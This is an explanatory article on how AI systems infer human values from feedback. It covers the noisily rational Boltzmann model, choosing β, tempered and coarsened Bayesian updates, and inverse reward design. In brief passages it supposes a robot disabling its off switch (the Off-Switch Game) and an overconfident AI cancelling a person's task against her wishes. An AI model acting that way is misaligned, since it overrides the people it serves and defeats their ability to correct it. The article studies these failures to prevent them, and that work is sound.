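# Treating human feedback as uncertain to make value inference more robust

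## How an AI infers what people want, and how it becomes too sure

Value inference is the branch of machine learning in which a system works out what people want from what they do, instead of following a goal that a programmer has fully specified. The system may watch someone drive, ask which of two answers they prefer, or register that they reached for the off switch. People misclick, misread questions and change their minds, so a system that treats every signal as accurate can become certain of something false and act on it. Some researchers therefore recommend having the system assume that people are less reliable than they may really be, so that it learns more slowly and stays open to correction.

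Inference is attractive because goals are hard to write down. Chess is an exception, as Van Roy points out in *Reward Learning* (2025), because a score of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position captures what a player wants. A reward function is a rule like this one, which gives each outcome or course of action a number for how good it is. The true reward is the reward function that would express what a person really wants, and the AI never sees it. The designer writes down a proxy reward, which can be very different from the true reward. Van Roy gives the example of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then turned his food and his daughter to gold.

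### Feedback as evidence

Feedback here means anything a person does that gives the AI evidence about what they want: a demonstration, a comparison, a correction, a stop command or a written reward function. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that each of these amounts to a choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the two options are explicit. In a demonstration, the options are all the ways the person could have done the task. Someone who hits a robot's off switch has chosen to have it stand still from that moment rather than carry on, which is evidence that the rest of its plan was worse than doing nothing. A designer who writes a reward function has likewise chosen it from the many they could have written.

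To use a choice as evidence, the AI needs an observation model: the assumed probability of each piece of feedback, given a candidate true reward. It also needs a prior, the probabilities it gives to the candidates before any feedback arrives. Bayes' rule then combines the two:

posterior(r) ∝ P(feedback | r) × prior(r)

For each candidate reward r, the AI multiplies r's prior probability by the probability of the observed feedback if r were the true reward. It then rescales the results so they add up to 1. These new probabilities, called the posterior, become the prior for the next piece of feedback.

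An AI can remain uncertain about what a person wants even when the person never errs, because several rewards may explain the same choice. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot is crossing a room with a rug, and a person compares two paths to the goal, one of which goes over the rug. The person's answer rules out rewards under which walking on the rug is good, but it doesn't show how much reaching the goal matters. Brown (2025), in *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems*, lists noise and this kind of ambiguity as the reasons an AI has to track its uncertainty about what people intend.

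The term P(feedback | r) contains everything the AI assumes about the person. Rohin Shah, who edited a series of essays on value learning for the AI Alignment Forum, pointed out in 2019 that the AI's update depends on these assumptions in any feedback system. Learning from demonstrations typically assumes that the demonstrator is noisily rational. Inverse reward design, which treats a written reward function as evidence, assumes that the function leads to good behaviour in the settings the designer had in mind, but perhaps not in others. Shah asked whether researchers could weaken such assumptions or do without them and, failing that, make them more realistic. Doing without them looks impossible within Bayes' rule, which needs some value for P(feedback | r). Most methods for treating feedback as uncertain weaken them instead.

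### The noisily rational person

The most common observation model is the Boltzmann rule, which borrows its form from physics. It makes a person exponentially more likely to choose an option the more reward that option carries:

P(choose c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

The sum runs over all the options c′ the person had. When the rationality coefficient β is 0, the person picks at random, and in the limit as β goes to infinity, they always pick the best option.

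There are two standard arguments for this formula. Jeon and colleagues derived it for a person who is content with "good enough", meaning their choices fall short of the best by some fixed amount on average. Among all the ways of choosing that fit this description, the Boltzmann rule builds in the least extra information, and a larger shortfall corresponds to a lower β. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the other argument, in which a person values each option with some random error and then picks the one that looks best. If the errors follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the person's choices follow the Boltzmann rule exactly. Neither argument is evidence that people behave this way. The rule also implies that the relative odds of choosing two options stay the same whatever else is on offer, which Kaufmann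 and colleagues think human irrationality may well violate.

With just two options the formula shrinks to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B | r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function of the difference in reward. At β = 1, a difference of 0 gives a 50% chance of choosing A, a difference of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 4 gives 98%. So under this model, people often choose the worse option when the rewards are close, but almost never when they are far apart. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the model as a standard choice for training language models on human preferences. In that training, people compare pairs of outputs, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a neural network that predicts how highly people would rate an output.

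The formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing. It also multiplies β by reward, so doubling all the rewards while halving β leaves every probability the same. Researchers therefore cannot estimate β from comparisons alone, as Kaufmann and colleagues note; they need answers about a reward that is already known. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues observed in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) that many researchers leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1. If a neural network can scale its rewards freely, this does little more than choose a unit. Once something else fixes the size of the rewards, setting β to 1 becomes a claim about how reliably people choose the option with the higher reward.

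### One answer, two hypotheses

An AI might have to choose between two answers, A and B, while considering only two hypotheses about the reward. Under hypothesis 1, A is worth 2 more than B; under hypothesis 2, it is worth 2 less. The AI initially gives each hypothesis a 50% probability, and β is 1.

The person chooses A. The chance of that choice was 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 88%, under hypothesis 1 and about 12% under hypothesis 2. Since the priors were equal, the posterior probability of hypothesis 1 is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12), or about 88%, up from 50%.

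The effect of several answers is easier to follow in odds. Each choice of A multiplies the odds on hypothesis 1 by e², about 7.4, and each choice of B divides them by the same number. Two choices of A raise the probability of hypothesis 1 to 98.2%. Three raise it to 99.75%, which leaves about one chance in 400 that the AI has the person's wishes backwards.

### When the posterior is too narrow

An AI's posterior is only as reliable as the observation model behind it. The AI is overconfident when its posterior is narrower than the evidence warrants. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) measures this using entropy, which is how spread out a set of probabilities is. It compares the entropy of a robot's beliefs with that of an ideal learner that knows the person's true abilities. The robot is too sure if its beliefs have less entropy than the ideal learner's.

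*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives some idea of how large the gap can be with real people. Participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own queries, where one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

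If a person gives their usual answer with probability p on each occasion, independently, the two occasions agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 0.68 when p is 0.8, so 68% agreement implies that people give their usual answer about 80% of the time, not 68%. The calculation is rough, since it treats all pairs as equally hard and ignores ties. Suppose the person in the example is this consistent and their usual answer reflects the true reward. Then one choice of A justifies 80% confidence in hypothesis 1, but the AI arrives at 88%. Three choices of A justify 98.5% confidence, a one-in-65 chance of error, but the AI computes one in 400. By modestly overestimating the person's reliability, the AI has understated its chance of error by a factor of six, and that factor grows with each further choice of A.

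This flaw might be tolerable in a system that only makes predictions, but an AI that acts on the inferred reward also uses its confidence to decide whether to check. Suppose A is worth 1 and B is worth −1 under hypothesis 1, and the reverse under hypothesis 2. The AI can choose immediately, or it can first give up some reward to find out for certain which hypothesis is true. If it assigns hypothesis 1 a probability p of at least 0.5, it will give up at most 2(1 − p) for the check. This limit is 1 when p is 0.5, because guessing then gains nothing on average. After three choices of A, the evidence warrants a limit of about 0.03, but the overconfident AI's limit is about 0.005. If a check uses up 0.02 of reward, the overconfident AI skips it even though it is worth making. If hypothesis 2 is true, that AI picks A and loses 1, while an AI that had learned nothing would have checked and ended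 up with 0.98.

In this sense, false certainty is worse than ignorance. Van Roy makes the same point about Midas. A genie that knew it might have misunderstood his wish could have asked about the food before doing much damage. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) mathematically models a robot that can disable its own off switch. In the model, uncertainty about what the human wants gives the robot a positive incentive to leave the switch alone, provided the human is somewhat rational.

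Jonnavittula and Losey give the example of a robot arm that learns to carry coffee from a user who has poor control of the joystick and cannot avoid spilling at least three quarters of the cup. The robot considers two opposite rewards, one for keeping the cup upright and one for spilling, and wrongly assumes that the user could have made any movement. The demonstration spills a lot compared with those other movements, so the robot concludes that the user wants to spill the coffee. Jonnavittula and Losey proved that, when the user is perfectly rational, a robot that overestimates what the user can do may at worst assign probability 1 to a wrong reward, while one that underestimates it may at worst learn nothing and keep its prior. Their proof is about which options a person has, and β describes how well the person chooses among them, but in both cases overestimating the person is riskier than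 underestimating them.

An AI can become too sure of what someone wants even when it allows for some noise in their behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans simulated an AI watching Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, cares about it, and puts it off until the last day. One version of the AI assumed that Alice chooses optimally apart from random noise of unknown strength. After watching her relax for six days, it was very confident that the task mattered less to her than the effort of doing it. When she did the work on day nine, its estimate jumped back almost to where it had started, because it could now explain all nine days only as very noisy behaviour. Another version allowed that Alice might give too much weight to the present, and it never became confident that she did not care. If the first version had been able to cancel the task on day six, it would have done so.

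### Real noise, modelled noise and noise assumed on purpose

The word "noise" covers several things in this literature, and mixing them up causes confusion.

Real noise comes from people themselves, as when they changed their minds in the three-day test, but even this kind of noise covers different things. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for A, which an AI can reasonably learn. They distinguish this from people who have no preference and answer because the form requires it, and from answers that shift with the wording or order of the options. The distinction matters in practice. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

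Modelled noise is a property of the AI. Any system that uses the Boltzmann rule with a finite β treats feedback as noisy, whether or not anyone has measured the real noise. The two may match, and researchers can try to make them match, for instance by fitting a separate β to each person who gives feedback.

Designers who practice deliberate uncertainty go further and set the assumed noise higher than anything they have measured, because they expect the observation model to be wrong in ways they cannot list and would rather learn too little than too much. Ghosal and colleagues recommend this for β when no accurate estimate is available. Statisticians use a similar idea. In *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening*, Miller and Dunson (2015) warned that even a small violation of a model's assumptions can have a large effect on a Bayesian result. They proposed an update that is approximately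 the same as raising the likelihood, P(feedback | r), to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1 gives the ordinary update and a power of 0 leaves the prior unchanged. With a power of one half, a single choice of A in the two-hypothesis example raises the probability of hypothesis 1 to 73% instead of 88%. The AI then needs twice as many answers to become equally sure, even if the person was reliable all along.

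The noise is usually added to the AI's interpretation of the feedback, while the feedback itself is left unchanged. If someone clicks on A, the data still records a click on A, but the AI draws a weaker conclusion from it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) does this by lowering β for answers that a language model flags as probably biased. Randomly flipping some of the recorded answers would also make the AI less certain, but it would destroy information that no later correction to the model could recover.

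## Assuming the human is less reliable

The simplest way to make an AI less sure of what someone wants is to lower the rationality coefficient β. In the example with two hypotheses, A is worth either 2 more than B or 2 less. Each answer for A multiplies the odds on hypothesis 1 by e^(2β), and each answer for B divides them by e^(2β), so only the lead of one answer over the other matters. Someone who chooses A seven times out of ten gives A a lead of four, and the odds become e^(8β). At β = 1 that is about 2,981 to 1. At β = 0.25 it is 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88%. An AI with β = 1 reaches that probability after one answer for A.

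The drawback is that the AI learns more slowly. If the human keeps choosing A 70% of the time, the AI with β = 0.25 needs 40 answers to become as sure as the other AI was after ten.

The ten answers best fit a β of about 0.42, which lies between the two values and gives odds of about 30 to 1. At that β, a person who prefers A by 2 would choose it 70% of the time, compared with 88% at β = 1 and 62% at β = 0.25. Ten answers are too few to determine β, since a person with β = 1 would still choose A seven times or fewer in about one run out of nine. With more data, a designer could measure β instead of guessing it.

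Lowering β does little to account for slips on easy questions. If A were better by 40, even the AI with β = 0.25 would put the chance of a wrong answer at about 1 in 22,000. People misclick more often than that, which is a reason to also give the model a fixed chance of error.

### Measuring β and guessing it

Ghosal and colleagues tested how much the assumed β matters, using a simulated robot on a ten-by-ten grid of tiles in four colours. Each reward function gave every colour a value, and the robot had to infer those values from a simulated person's feedback. The person could demonstrate a route, compare two routes, or make an emergency stop by choosing when to halt a route the robot was following.

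To measure β, the researchers gave the person four known reward functions, collected five pieces of feedback on each, and picked the β that made this feedback most probable. The fitted values were off by about 0.05 on average. The robot then received five pieces of feedback about an unknown reward and interpreted them using the fitted β, a default of 1, or the person's real β. The researchers scored the robot by its regret, which is 0 if it does as well as it would with the true reward and 1 if it does no better than a robot moving at random.

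When the person's real β was far below the default of 1, using the default led to much higher regret than using the fitted value, which did about as well as the real one. The robot lost little by using the default when the real β was above 1. This asymmetry is the main evidence for Ghosal and colleagues' advice to err towards underestimating β.

Underestimation did somewhat worsen results on a second measure, the squared distance between the inferred colour values and the true ones. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to the fact that adding a constant to every value changes the numbers but not necessarily the behaviour. A flat posterior could also explain it. They represented each reward as a vector of four numbers, scaled to length 1, and used the posterior average as the robot's estimate. The average of many such vectors pointing in different directions is short, so it can be far from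 the true reward even when it points in the right direction.

In other simulations, the person had a bias that no value of β describes exactly. A myopic person cared too little about later rewards, an "extremal" one attended mostly to the most intense moment, and an optimistic one overestimated the chance of good outcomes. With demonstrations from myopic or extremal people, the fitted β worked better than the default, but often much worse than an exact model of the bias. For a person with both biases, regret was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the exact model. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the last two are too close to tell apart.

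Fitting β did not help when the person was optimistic. The β that best described optimistic behaviour varied from one reward function to another, so a value measured on known reward functions didn't carry over to an unknown one. At extreme levels of optimism, all the candidate reward functions explained the behaviour about equally badly. Fitting β also helped little with emergency stops by a myopic person.

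Ghosal and colleagues also varied the default using myopic demonstrations. A default of 0.5 brought the robot's performance closer to the fitted version's, and a default of 5 made it worse. This is their most direct test of deliberately assuming that a biased person is less reliable, but it covers only one bias and one kind of feedback.

Their study with real people had only seven users, aged 21 to 58, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations hard by running the game at six steps a second and having the marker keep sliding if the user pressed nothing. Comparisons had no time limit and came with a count of the steps spent on each colour. The researchers fitted β on four of a user's reward functions and tested it on the fifth.

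The fitted β did better than the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not clearly better for comparisons (p = 0.34), where users made few mistakes. The difference was clearest when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). The averages cover 35 trials, five from each user, and trials from the same person are not independent. If the tests treated them as independent, the p-values overstate the evidence. The study never set β below the fitted value, so it supports measuring β more than it supports underestimating it.

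### Testing the proofs

Ghosal and colleagues also give three propositions in favour of a low β. Each one claims more than its proof delivers.

According to one proposition, if a person never errs, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the robot assumes, meaning that no other candidate reward makes the person's choice more probable. The proof uses only the numerator of the Boltzmann fraction, exp(β · r(choice)), and omits the sum in the denominator, which also depends on the reward.

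Two candidate rewards can both favour A over B, one by 1 and the other by 3. At every finite β above 0, the candidate with the larger gap makes a choice of A more probable. At β = 1, it gives A a probability of 95%, against 73% for the other. So if the person prefers A by 1, the true reward does not maximize the probability of choosing A. Giving all rewards the same length, as in the grid experiments, doesn't repair the proof, because rewards of equal length can still differ in the gap between A and B.

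Suppose a perfectly consistent person who prefers A by 1 chooses it ten times in a row. A robot that assumes β = 5 favours the larger of the two candidate gaps by only 1.07 to 1, while a robot that assumes β = 0.25 favours it by 6.6 to 1. The second robot assumes frequent mistakes, so a strong preference explains ten identical answers much better than a weak one. Both robots infer that A is better, but the one with the low β may give up too much of something else to get it.

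Another proposition is that the robot becomes more confident as β rises. The proof covers only the two ends of the range. At β = 0 the robot keeps its prior, and as β goes to infinity it rules out every reward under which the person's choice was not the best one. Confidence need not rise steadily between those ends. With the same two candidates, equal priors and one choice of A, the probability of the larger gap rises from 50% at β = 0 to about 57% near β = 0.7. It then falls back towards 50%, because both candidates make A nearly certain at high β. The entropy of the posterior therefore falls and then rises.

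The remaining proposition states that when the person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward decreases exponentially as β increases. However, the proof shows only that an upper bound on this likelihood falls exponentially, and the likelihood itself can rise at first. If three options are worth 10, 9 and 0 and the person takes the 9, the likelihood of the true reward is 33% at β = 0. It climbs to 42% near β = 0.2 before dropping to 27% at β = 1 and below 1% at β = 5. The initial rise occurs because a low but positive β makes choosing the 9 much more probable than choosing the 0, but only slightly less probable than choosing the 10.

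There is still a narrower argument for a low β. After a single comparison, whatever the prior, raising β never lowers the total probability of the rewards that rank the chosen option higher, so a lower β never makes the robot more confident that the chosen option is better. If the answer was a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls steadily as β rises, because the wrong choice out of two is always the worst one available. As β goes to infinity, one mistake permanently rules out the true reward, provided that some other candidate reward ranks the mistaken choice higher. At β = 0, the robot learns nothing from the answer. Values in between can distort its estimate of how much things matter.

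### Choosing which question to ask

A β that is too low can do more harm when the AI uses it to decide what to ask. In Ghosal and colleagues' experiments, the robot picked the request with the highest expected information gain, which is the average amount by which the response would change its probabilities. In the two-hypothesis example, the expected information gain from the first answer is 0.47 bits at β = 1 but only 0.04 bits at β = 0.25, where one bit would settle the question. An AI that wrongly assumes β = 0.25 therefore underestimates the expected information from the comparison about elevenfold. It may request something less useful or not ask at all.

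The best kind of feedback also depends on β. When Ghosal and colleagues assumed the same β for all three kinds, demonstrations were most informative when people were reliable, and comparisons were most informative when they were unreliable. They explained this with a toy model in which a demonstrator can choose from every option, including many bland ones that reveal little about the reward. A noisy demonstrator often picks one of those, but a comparison can leave them out and offer two extremes.

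They then separated the β the robot used to choose requests from the β it used to interpret responses. In one test, the person's real β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for emergency stops and 10 for comparisons, while the default was 1 for all three. The default was therefore ten times the real value for demonstrations and a tenth of it for comparisons. Here the correct β mattered more for choosing requests than for interpreting responses, where the default only understated how reliable the comparisons were.

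The result changed when the default β was 10 and the real values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops. The robot still mostly requested demonstrations, the most reliable kind of feedback, but it inferred far too much from them. The correct β therefore mattered more for interpreting feedback than for choosing which kind to request.

These results suggest using two values of β: the best available estimate for choosing questions, and a lower one for interpreting the answers.

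### Why a larger reward can cancel a lower β

In the two-hypothesis example, lowering β had to weaken the AI's conclusion because the hypotheses fixed the gap between A and B at 2. A neural network that can scale its rewards freely can offset a lower β by learning a larger gap. If 70% of people prefer A, it learns a gap of 0.85 at β = 1 and a gap of 3.4 at β = 0.25. Its predictions are the same in both cases, so lowering β doesn't make it more cautious. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same problem in competitive games, where assuming the wrong level of randomness in the players' choices gives the inferred rewards the wrong scale.

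The lower β could even make the final system less cautious. Developers often train a language model to earn a high reward while penalising it for departing from its original behaviour. If they keep the penalty fixed and don't rescale the rewards, a reward gap four times as large pushes the model further from that behaviour.

The reward gap between A and B can also grow without limit if people always choose A in the training data, because a larger gap always fits the data better. Lowering β only slows this growth. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes Bradley–Terry reward models whose predicted probabilities converge to 1, and adds a penalty that restrains the gap.

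A lower β has an effect only if something else limits the rewards. If the reward gap can never exceed 2, an AI with β = 0.25 can never predict a choice of A with more than 62% probability, however one-sided the data. Ghosal and colleagues limited the rewards by giving them all the same length. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) defines the reward as a weighted sum of several components whose weights must add up to 1. This constraint makes it possible to estimate β separately if the comparisons are varied enough.

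Instead of lowering β, a developer can get the same caution by strengthening a penalty on large rewards. If the penalty grows with the square of the gap, making it 16 times as strong while keeping β at 1 has the same effect on the predictions as lowering β from 1 to 1/4.

Multiplying all the rewards by the same number cannot cancel differences in β between people or between questions. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the rewards together with a separate β for each worker, between −1 and 1, and rescales the rewards to a standard size after every round. A worker who answers at random gets a β near 0, and one who reliably chooses the worse option gets a negative β, so the method can learn from those answers by reversing them. Reversing the sign of every reward and every β would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the method needs a bias towards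 solutions in which most workers are honest. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) instead lets β depend on the context, and learns that dependence jointly with the reward.

Ignoring such differences can put the options in the wrong order. In an example from *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), people slightly prefer A to both B and C, and they prefer B to C about five times as strongly. One explanation is that A is best and that people paid close attention only when they compared B with C. A Bradley–Terry model with a single β ranks B first, even if that β is lowered. Giving every pair its own β doesn't solve the problem, because any set of rewards that agrees with the majority on each pair then fits the data exactly, and the sizes of the rewards mean nothing.

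Horter and colleagues compared a uniform β with one that varied from answer to answer. They built training data in which each question came with three answers that showed a cognitive bias and one that did not, then trained a language model on the resulting rewards. With a uniform β of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, the model answered about 1.7% of their larger set of questions correctly, down from 42.4% before this training. The score fell because most of the training answers were biased, and a uniform β leaves biased answers in the majority. Lowering β only for the answers that looked biased raised the score to 67.6%. In this version, β dropped sharply as the estimated chance of bias rose, from 0.95 at a 30% chance to 0.05 at a 50% chance.

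### Weakening the evidence as a whole

A designer can also leave β unchanged and raise the whole likelihood to a power below 1. In the two-hypothesis example, a power of 0.25 has exactly the same effect as cutting β from 1 to 0.25.

The methods differ when two candidate rewards agree about which option is better. At β = 5, the earlier candidates with gaps of 1 and 3 both make A nearly certain, so a choice of A favours the larger gap by only 1.007 to 1. A power of one quarter brings those odds even closer to 1. Cutting β to a quarter, from 5 to 1.25, raises them to 1.26 to 1, which makes the choice stronger evidence for the larger gap.

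A power below 1 always moves the odds between any two candidates back towards their prior odds. If all candidates start out equally probable, reducing the power never lowers the entropy of the posterior. The proposition about confidence therefore holds for the power, although it fails for β.

Choosing the power is harder. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) proposed learning it from the data. In the paper's simplest experiment, the correct curve was a flat line. About half the data points lay exactly at one spot on it and the rest were scattered around the line, but the statistical model assumed the same amount of scatter everywhere. As the data grew, ordinary Bayesian updating gave most of the probability to increasingly complicated curves, even though the flat line was among the candidates.

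Their method, SafeBayes, tries different powers and scores each by how well the resulting posterior predicts each data point from the earlier ones. With 100 data points, it chose a power of about 0.4 and predicted well. In their experiments, it did much better than ordinary updating when the model was wrong and hardly worse when the model was right. Treating the power as another unknown in the Bayesian calculation did not weaken the evidence nearly enough.

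These were regression problems and did not involve human feedback. But a set of comparisons may well contain easy and hard questions, and a single β would then be wrong for both.

A fixed power has the same weakness as a fixed low β, because enough answers eventually overwhelm it. Miller and Dunson let the power shrink as the number of observations grows. Their "coarsened" posterior requires only that the observed data resemble a sample from the model, whereas ordinary updating treats the data as an exact sample. This is approximately equivalent to raising the likelihood to the power α/(α + n), where n is the number of observations and α expresses how far the designer trusts the model. The n observations then count as nα/(α + n) observations, which is always less than α. With α = 10, ten answers count as five and a thousand count as 9.9.

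The odds on hypothesis 1, if 70% of the answers favour A, are as follows.

| Number of answers | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 1, evidence capped at α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,981 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 55 to 1 |
| 100 | 5.5 × 10³⁴ to 1 | 4.9 × 10⁸ to 1 | 1,440 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10³⁴⁷ to 1 | 7.2 × 10⁸⁶ to 1 | 2,754 to 1 |

With the cap, the odds can never exceed 2,981 to 1 as long as the share stays at 70%. An AI with β = 0.25 starts more cautiously, but by the hundredth answer it is far more certain than the capped AI. That certainty is justified if the other 30% of answers are independent slips, but not if the wording of the question nudged everyone towards A.

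Miller and Dunson show how to choose α for coin flips. If flawed data might shift the share of heads by ε, they suggest α = 1/(2ε²). A possible shift of 2 percentage points gives a cap of 1,250 flips, and a shift of 10 points gives a cap of 50. They tested the 2-point version on a fair coin whose data were corrupted so that heads came up 51% of the time. With enough flips, ordinary updating ruled out a fair coin, while the coarsened posterior kept giving it a high probability. When heads came up 56% of the time, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened posterior also rejected the fair coin.

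Like a low β, the cap limits how sure the AI becomes but cannot reverse a wrong majority. If the feedback is more reliable than the designer assumed, the AI stays less certain than it should be, however much feedback it gets. And because the power changes with n, the AI can't just update its last posterior when a new answer arrives. It has to keep the earlier answers and reweigh them all each time.

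### Underestimating what the person could have done

In the coffee example, the robot went wrong because it overestimated what the user could do with the joystick, and no positive β would have corrected the error. Jonnavittula and Losey therefore underestimate the person's options on purpose. Their robot compares a demonstration only with similar or simpler movements. It generates these alternatives by adding small random errors to the demonstration, reducing the number of joystick inputs, or holding the inputs steadier. If most of them spill more coffee than the demonstration did, the robot concludes that the user was trying to keep the cup upright.

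The robot could instead wait to see what else the user does, but people who are trying to teach seldom show their worst options. Jonnavittula and Losey calculated that if a user with β = 5 can only tilt the cup or flip it over, the chance of seeing a flip in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

They tested the method with ten students, who steered a robot arm through three tasks using a joystick that could not produce the movement they wanted. After three to five demonstrations per task, the robot estimated the true reward more accurately than one that assumed the students could have made any movement, and more accurately than one that considered only small random errors. The method should do best on tasks like these, and the study did not include people who could demonstrate exactly what they wanted.

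The proof that underestimating the options is safer also assumes the robot knows that the person is perfectly rational. If β is finite, the guarantee can fail. Suppose the true reward gives options a, b and c the values 2, 1 and 0, a rival reward gives them 2, 0 and 3, and the person correctly chooses a. With β = 1 and all three options in the model, the choice favours the true reward by 2.6 to 1. If the robot wrongly leaves out c, the choice favours the rival by 1.2 to 1, because the robot no longer counts the person's rejection of c, which was the best evidence against the rival.

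## Treating a written reward function as evidence

Designers settle on a reward function by trial and error, and they can test it only in situations they have thought of. It can therefore misstate what they want, even though it assigns a number to every outcome. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat the function as evidence of what the designer wants and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

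"Inverse Reward Design" describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to drive to a pot of gold. She expects it to encounter grass and dirt paths, so she writes a function that rewards reaching the gold quickly and penalises driving on grass. The robot does well in her tests. Later it reaches a place with lava, which her function does not penalise because she never considered it. A robot that takes the function literally will drive through the lava if that is the fastest way to the gold.

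### The designer's problem in reverse

Alice picks a reward function knowing that the robot will optimise it in a training environment, and she wants the resulting behaviour to score highly under the true reward. In inverse reward design, the robot infers the true reward from the function she picked, the training environment, and how it would have behaved there under each function she could have written instead.

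The inference assumes only that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy reward that produces better behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true reward. This assumption does not extend to other environments.

To turn this into probabilities, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe each route by its features, which are measurable properties such as the number of steps and the number of grass squares. A reward function is a list of weights, w, one for each feature, and the reward for a route is the weighted sum of its features. Let φ(p) be the average features of the routes that the robot takes in the training environment when it optimises the proxy p. The observation model is then:

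P(p | w) = exp(β · w·φ(p)) / Z(w)

The term w·φ(p) is the reward that the proxy's behaviour earns in training if w is the true reward. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β · w·φ(p′)) over every proxy p′ that Alice could have written. This is the Boltzmann rule with whole reward functions as the options. Bayes' rule turns it around:

P(w | p) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ(p)) / Z(w)

These formulas depend on the numbers Alice wrote only through φ(p), the behaviour those numbers lead to. If two proxies produce the same routes in training, the robot learns the same thing from either.

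Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people understand one another. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The robot likewise considers what Alice would probably have written if she had wanted something else.

Suppose that on Alice's training map, the robot can reach the gold by a shortcut across two squares of grass or by a dirt path that is four steps longer. Each step has a penalty of 1. The robot considers two possible extra penalties for a square of grass, 1 and 3, and two for a square of lava, 0 and 10. It gives all four combinations the same prior probability, and Alice could have written any of them. The shortcut is better by 2 if the grass penalty is 1, and the dirt path is better by 2 if it is 3.

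Alice writes a grass cost of 3 and a lava cost of 0. For simplicity, assume the robot always takes the best route under the function she writes, which here is the dirt path. Two of her four options lead to the dirt path and two to the short cut. With β = 1, the probability that she would write this function is therefore e² / (2e² + 2), or 44%, if grass really costs 3, but only 6% if it really costs 1. The robot becomes 88% sure that grass costs 3.

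### Every function Alice could have written

With four possible proxies, Z(w) has four terms. Realistic problems have a huge or infinite number of possible proxies, and to compute Z(w) the robot must work out how it would behave under each one.

The robot can't leave Z(w) out. A candidate that added 100 to every route's reward would multiply the numerator by e^(100β) and look far more probable, although it would give Alice no reason to write anything different. Dividing by Z(w) cancels the increase. The constant that rescales the posterior is the same for every candidate, so common sampling methods never have to compute it, but they can't skip Z(w), because it changes from one candidate to the next. Statisticians call this kind of problem doubly intractable.

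Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One replaces the full sum with a sum over a random sample of proxies. For each candidate w, it also adds the term for the proxy equal to w, which improved the results. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that this helps because the largest term in a sum of exponentials often accounts for most of the total, and no behaviour scores higher under w than the one that optimises w. The robot can plan once for each sampled proxy and reuse the result, but it needs a new plan for every candidate it evaluates.

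The other approximation sums over routes instead of proxies:

P(w | p) ∝ P(w) · [exp(w·φ(p)) / Σ exp(w·φ(ξ))]^β

The sum runs over every route ξ on the training map. The expression in brackets is the probability that a noisily rational driver with β = 1 would demonstrate a route with the features φ(p). Raising it to the power β has the same effect as seeing β such demonstrations. The robot works out how it would drive in training under Alice's function, then learns as if an expert had demonstrated that behaviour β times. The better it estimates Alice is at designing rewards, the more demonstrations it counts.

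In this version, β acts as a power on the evidence as a whole, so lowering it always moves the robot back towards its prior. But the approximation can differ noticeably from the original formula. Suppose the robot also considers a grass cost of 5, which would make the dirt path better by 6. At β = 5, the original formula barely distinguishes a cost of 5 from a cost of 3, because under either one Alice would almost certainly write a function that leads to the dirt path. The approximation favours the higher cost by 1.9 to 1, because it treats her function like the choices of five fairly unreliable drivers, who would be more likely to all avoid the grass if it were very bad.

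### Why the robot stays unsure about lava

The lava weight didn't affect any of these calculations, because no route on the training map crosses lava. The weight is always multiplied by zero, so it drops out of the numerator and every term in Z(w), whatever the value of β.

| β | Probability that grass costs 3 | Probability that lava costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 62% | 50% |
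| 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 5 | 99.995% | 50% |

The robot's belief about the lava weight stays at its prior even if the robot thinks Alice never makes mistakes. This is exactly true if the prior treats the lava and grass weights as independent. If the robot expected people who dislike grass to dislike lava too, what it learned about grass would also change its belief about lava.

In an interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI risk, Hadfield-Menell explained that changing the value assigned to lava would not have changed what the robot did in development, so there is no reason to expect that the designer thought hard about it.

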